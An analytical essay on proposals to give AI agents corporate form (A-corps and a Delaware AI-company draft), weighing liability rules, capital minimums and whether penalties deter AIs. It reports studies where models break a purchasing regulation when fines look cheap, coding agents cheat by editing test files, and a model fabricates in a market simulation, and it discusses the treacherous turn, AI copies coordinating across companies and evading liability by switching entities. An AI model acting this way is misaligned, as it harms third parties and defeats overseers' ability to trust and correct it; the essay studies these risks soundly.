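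The Delaware General Assembly draft includes a version of Ayres and Balkin's answer to the problem of intent. Courts would presume that an AI intended its actions and any consequences a reasonable person would have foreseen. They would also presume that it knew anything it could derive from its training. Arbel and colleagues offer no comparable rule, though a court would need one to decide whether an A-corp had committed fraud.

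Both designs give owners limited liability by default, but an AIC's total assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum set by the secretary of state, and it would need at least that minimum in cash. If it fell short, a victim could try to hold the owner liable for what the AI did during the shortfall. Owners of a well-funded company would still be liable if they used it to commit fraud or willfully break the law, or if they allowed it to do business they should have known was outside its registered purpose.

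Another provision could go much further by requiring the owner to add money whenever the company fell below the required level, and letting creditors enforce that duty. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and an AIC with $150,000 in cash and no debts loses a lawsuit for $1 million. Under ordinary limited liability, the victim would get $150,000. But to meet the requirement again, the company would need more than $1.1 million, so the owner would have to add over $950,000, and the victim could be paid in full.

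That would come close to unlimited liability. Yet the draft also protects owners from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because they own it. Unless lawmakers rewrite one of these provisions, a court would have to decide which prevails. Even a modest cash minimum would do more for victims than the A-corp proposal, which sets none and relies on courts to pierce the corporate veil.

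### Objections to the Delaware draft

Records that companies submit to the trial's regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and Quinn notes that this exemption raises questions about transparency and accountability. On October 26, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, announced an investigation into the plan. The headline of his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, cites "potential for harm" and "lack of transparency". He wrote to Governor Matt Meyer that day to request documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

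Secrecy would also make the trial less useful as evidence. The committee would have to publish a final report, but outside researchers could not check its findings against the companies' records.

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points to a possible conflict of interest, because the plan's co-authors are the official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it. Under the draft, Patibanda-Sanchez's office would review applications, set the minimum capital and appoint two of the committee's ten voting members. The attorney general and the chief justice would also vote.

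Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the draft in the General Assembly as of November 19. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it would impose a $1,000 annual tax on every AIC.

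## Would the threat of losing assets change what an AI does?

A registry of A-corps would help victims find a human owner even if AIs ignored every lawsuit. Arbel and colleagues also expect AIs to avoid causing harm, because paying damages would leave them with less money for their goals. This claim distinguishes the A-corp from proposals to hold only people responsible. So far, the experiments provide only indirect evidence about it.

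### Do AI models respond to penalties?

Penalties work on people because they frustrate desires, cause fear or inflict pain. An AI may have no desires, fears or pain, so critics may object that the proposal treats AIs as if they had human minds. Arbel and colleagues reply that they use words like "want" for an AI only to describe and predict its behavior. A system that pursues a goal will switch methods when one becomes less effective, as a coding agent does when it moves its work to the cloud because the local hardware is too slow. Arbel and colleagues point out that even E. coli bacteria change direction to approach nutrients and avoid toxins.

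This reply deals with objections about consciousness, but it doesn't establish that legal penalties would work. A bacterium meets the toxin directly, whereas an AI considering a breach of contract has to weigh an immediate gain against a judgment that a court might give, perhaps years later. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) is skeptical of such agents, on the grounds that their agency is "flawed" and that developers don't generally build them to be rational. Many scholars would therefore hold the companies that provide them liable, as for a defective product, but the paper itself advises providers and users to agree by contract how to share liability.

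For readers who doubt that AIs respond to incentives, Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation in which real language models react to changing legal payoffs. They report no results from it.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve language models the job of purchasing assistant at an invented company. The assistant had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges, and an environmental regulation covered purchases above $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the environmental certificate charged $5,200, while one without it charged $2,800, delivered sooner and offered better quality. Some prompts mentioned no fine. Others described a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely but possible" audit, a $4,800 fine with a possible audit, or a $7,200 fine with a likely one. Each model faced each combination 25 times.

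Several models complied less often when threatened with a small fine than when no fine was mentioned. When told that the law required certified suppliers, Gemini 3 Flash chose one every time if no fine was mentioned, 34% of the time with the small fine, and every time with the large one. When the models were told only that a regulation existed, the small fine cut Kimi K2.5's compliance from 93% to 40% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 71% to 20%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centers, where parents came later after the centers began fining lateness, because they treated the fine as a price. If "unlikely" means one chance in five, the small fine had an expected cost of $480, far less than the $2,400 the company would save by breaking the rule.

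Other influences mattered as much as the size of the fine. News that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. But a board policy of putting cost first reduced compliance to 4% or less in five models, however large the fine. When an employee said the purchase was urgent, no model complied more than 9% of the time under the softer wording and the small fine. An instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked brought only one of the twelve models, Qwen 3.5 Flash, back to 100% compliance.

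Gemini's recovery under the large fine supports the view that some models weigh penalties when they are likely and large enough. However, the company would have paid the fine, and the model had nothing of its own to lose. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model would hold back to protect money it needed for its own goals.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested the effect of threatening the AI itself. They gave coding agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. An agent could pass all five tests only by cheating, which meant editing the test file or writing code to fit the faulty test. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

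A threat of shutdown made little difference to those three models, which cheated 67% of the time with it and 68% without any pressure. Repeated criticism for failing raised the figure to 86%. The researchers meant the threat as pressure to succeed, not as a punishment for cheating, so the result doesn't show that punishment would fail to deter cheating. But it also gives no sign that these models would do more to avoid being shut down.

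A warning that a human auditor would review every file change had mixed effects. GPT-5.6's cheating fell from 97% to 75%, and that of Kimi K3, which the researchers added later, fell from 57 cheats in 60 attempts to 26. The warning hardly changed how often DeepSeek and Qwen cheated, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time. These comparisons are exploratory. In the main test, which Ozer and Nti had registered in advance, the warning's overall effect was too uncertain to count as a finding.

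The models' stated reasons did not reliably predict which of them would respond to the auditor. In written dilemmas, Qwen and DeepSeek sometimes justified refusing a shortcut by the risk of getting caught, yet they ignored the auditor. GPT-5.6, which gave mainly moral reasons and never mentioned that risk, was more careful when the auditor was present. An added instruction worked far better than the warning. When Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification took priority and that they should leave the faulty test failing, none of them cheated in 280 further attempts. In cases like this, a person who gives clearer instructions can prevent more cheating than a threat to the AI would.

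Models may also misjudge how much they can get away with. In the simulated market of *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), sellers lost reputation when complaints rose above a tolerated level. A language model told to exploit that tolerance fabricated far more than it could get away with, and its reputation collapsed. It harmed buyers much more than a seller who calculated perfectly would have. A rule that penalized every excess complaint restrained the model better than one that applied only after complaints crossed a threshold, because the second rule let it profit between penalties. Lawsuits are more like the second rule, since damages come rarely and in large amounts.

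Some simulations tell the model what it has at stake. In *Law in Silico* (2025), the model that runs a company has the "sole mission" of maximizing the company's capital and profits, but an A-corp's keyholder might care about the company's money only as a means to other goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that developers could train AIs as whole A-corps, rewarding the company's performance instead of a single model's. This might make the AIs more responsive to the law. But a developer who could train an AI to take lawsuits seriously could perhaps also train it directly to avoid causing harm.

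### Whose money is at stake?

The threat of losing resources influences an AI only if it expects to use them. The owner's right to take out the profits and close the company therefore weakens the threat. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that the owner has this right.

Suppose a Claude agent wants, among other things, to improve the lives of factory-farmed animals, and it runs an online shop for an owner who has no interest in animals. The shop earns $20,000, and the owner withdraws everything except $500 for stock and computing power. A court that later orders the shop to pay $20,000 can take only the $500, none of which would have gone to the animals. If the shop is still a good business, the owner may replace the $500 the next day. Courts can reverse some transfers made to cheat creditors, but an owner who regularly takes profits from a healthy company is usually doing nothing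 wrong.

The problem is smaller if the AI wants what its owner wants. An AI whose goal is to make its owner rich has a reason to avoid lawsuits even if the owner receives every dollar of profit. But the case for penalizing AIs directly rests on AIs whose goals differ from their principals', and owners have the least reason to leave these AIs money to spend on those goals.

In the same footnote, Arbel and colleagues answer that an owner might choose to fund a productive AI's goals as a kind of salary. This could make sense if AIs did better work when they had their own budgets. But the owner would need some idea of what those goals were, and the AI could not sue if the owner broke a promise to fund them.

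### Copies in different A-corps

Arbel and colleagues say their proposal can govern AIs that care about their copies "as long as those copies are contained within the same A-corp". But nothing would keep the copies in one A-corp, and a popular model might run thousands of A-corps for owners who had never met.

Suppose copies of one model run 1,000 A-corps and share the goal of making a secret document public, no matter which of them publishes it. If one company publishes it illegally and loses everything in the lawsuit, the copies have still achieved their goal, and the other 999 companies keep their money. This is like the second version of the Anna and Betty story, in which punishing one twin doesn't discourage the other.

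Penalties would work better if the copies wanted to maximize something, such as the number of users they help, because any money a court took from one company would leave less to spend on their shared goal. Even so, the copies could have the poorest company take the legal risks while richer ones benefited. A company that expected a lawsuit could also overpay another for its services, much as Anna gives Betty her money before a court can seize it.

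A court could respond by making all 1,000 companies pay. It would first have to show that their AIs shared a goal, which is the question A-corps were supposed to make unnecessary. A registry can't show this, because it only identifies which companies have the same owner. The court would also take money from 999 owners who had no connection with the offense.

### Splitting assets among companies

An AI that expects to lose its company's assets may still take too little care if the company has few of them. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too little to pay the damages a court may award.

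Suppose an A-corp runs a delivery business that has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million accident. A $10,000 precaution that cuts the chance to 0.5% is worth buying, because it prevents $15,000 of expected harm. A company with $1 million would buy it to avoid paying those damages. But a company with only $100,000 can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it 1.5% of $100,000, or $1,500. It does better to take the risk. A company would need about $667,000 in assets to break even on the precaution.

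An owner with $1 million could also divide it equally among ten companies, each making a tenth of the deliveries. Each company's chance of causing the accident would then be 0.2% without the precaution and 0.05% with it. If they shared the cost of the precaution equally, each would pay $1,000 to reduce its expected loss by $150.

| Who makes the deliveries | Expected saving from the precaution | Cost of the precaution |
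|---|---|---|
| One company with $1 million | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| One company with $100,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 |
| Ten companies with $100,000 each | $150 each, $1,500 in all | $1,000 each, $10,000 in all |

The owner is as rich as before, but a victim with $1 million in losses would get at most $100,000 unless a court pierced the corporate veil. The figures also depend on victims always finding the right company. If they found it only half the time, the precaution would save even the company with $1 million just $7,500, so the company would have no financial reason to buy it. An A-corp registry would help victims find the right company.

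In a paper on limited liability for AI entities, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can divide their business among many entities that each hold little capital. Requiring a minimum amount of capital for each entity then becomes ineffective, he argues (abstract posted in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*).

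Zucca also raises a problem that would remain even if nobody split their assets. Many entities will run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once. Spreading money across companies protects against separate accidents but not against one that involves them all. The model's developer is in the best position to prevent such defects but, he argues, currently bears only a small fraction of the harm they cause.

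Zucca compares this to securitization, in which a lender bundles loans and sells them to investors. A lender that has sold its loans has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay, so regulators make it keep at least 5% of the risk. By his account, an AI developer would have to bear nearly all the losses that the companies using its model could not pay. If nobody could observe how much safety work the developer did, it would have to bear the full harm from the model's defects.

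Ordinary capital rules may not help either. Insurance regulators use a standard that requires a company to hold enough capital to stay solvent with 99.5% probability. Suppose a defect has a 0.4% chance of making every delivery company fail together. That disaster is too rare to affect the required capital, so a company that reduced the chance to 0.1% would still have to hold the same amount.

Zucca would combine the liability of entities under common control. Zucca would also make developers liable for defects, require them to hold capital, and judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. Combined liability would work for the ten delivery companies, since together they would again have $1 million to lose, and disclosed ownership would make it easier to enforce. But combined liability would not change the behavior of an owner who had only $100,000 in total, and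 it would not cover copies that worked for unrelated owners. Developer liability could cover both cases, but it would place much of the responsibility on the firms that A-corps were meant to help the law look beyond.

In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues respond to the worry about splitting. They expect the costs of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage it, and think that having too many companies would hamper the business. They note that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But an owner may need only ten companies, and software could handle much of the extra administration.

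Human owners have done this too. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite, a man injured by a taxi sued an owner who allegedly held ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that an owner does not have to pay personally just because the company has too little money to compensate victims. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be stricter with A-corps, but they propose neither minimum capital nor compulsory insurance.

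### Patient AIs and harms too large to pay for

In AI safety, a "treacherous turn" is when an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. An A-corp might make this easier by helping the AI get rich.

Arbel and colleagues respond that such an AI would try to gather resources even without A-corps, in ways that were harder to see. If it acted through an A-corp, courts could watch its assets grow, and could seize them or dissolve the company. The AI would also have less reason to rebel if it could pursue its goals lawfully. Many other A-corps would depend on trade and legal order, so they might act together against one that threatened both. And the methods A-corps developed to monitor their own subagents could help people monitor A-corps.

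The strongest of these points is that authorities could see the AI's wealth and act early. The threat of damages is much weaker, because an AI planning a treacherous turn would wait until it thought courts could no longer stop it. Letting A-corps grow only if they had trustworthy records would not help, since this AI would have an excellent record. The argument that the AI could pursue its goals lawfully, which carries the footnote about withdrawals, depends on the owner leaving it money. Other A-corps would also be a poor safeguard if many ran the same model and shared its goals.

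Some harms would exceed anything an A-corp could pay. A company with $1 million that caused $10 billion of damage would lose no more than it would in a $1 million accident, so the threat of damages would give it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Arbel and colleagues cite the law professor Gabriel Weil, who proposes punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. These might influence a wealthy developer, but an A-corp with little money could not pay them either.

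At the end of the paper's second part, Arbel and colleagues promise to address "catastrophic one-shot harms" and "criminal evasion through identity-switching", but their discussion of objections covers neither. In a later version on the Institute for Law & AI's website, they repeat the promise and still don't address either problem.

An AI could commit a crime through one A-corp, then abandon it and carry on through another. The registry would reveal the connection if both had the same owner, but perhaps not if a copy of the AI found a new owner. Businesses prefer A-corps with property and a good reputation, which would partly deter switching. An AI that planned to trade for years would lose a lot by starting again without either, but one that could reach its goal with a single fraud would not.
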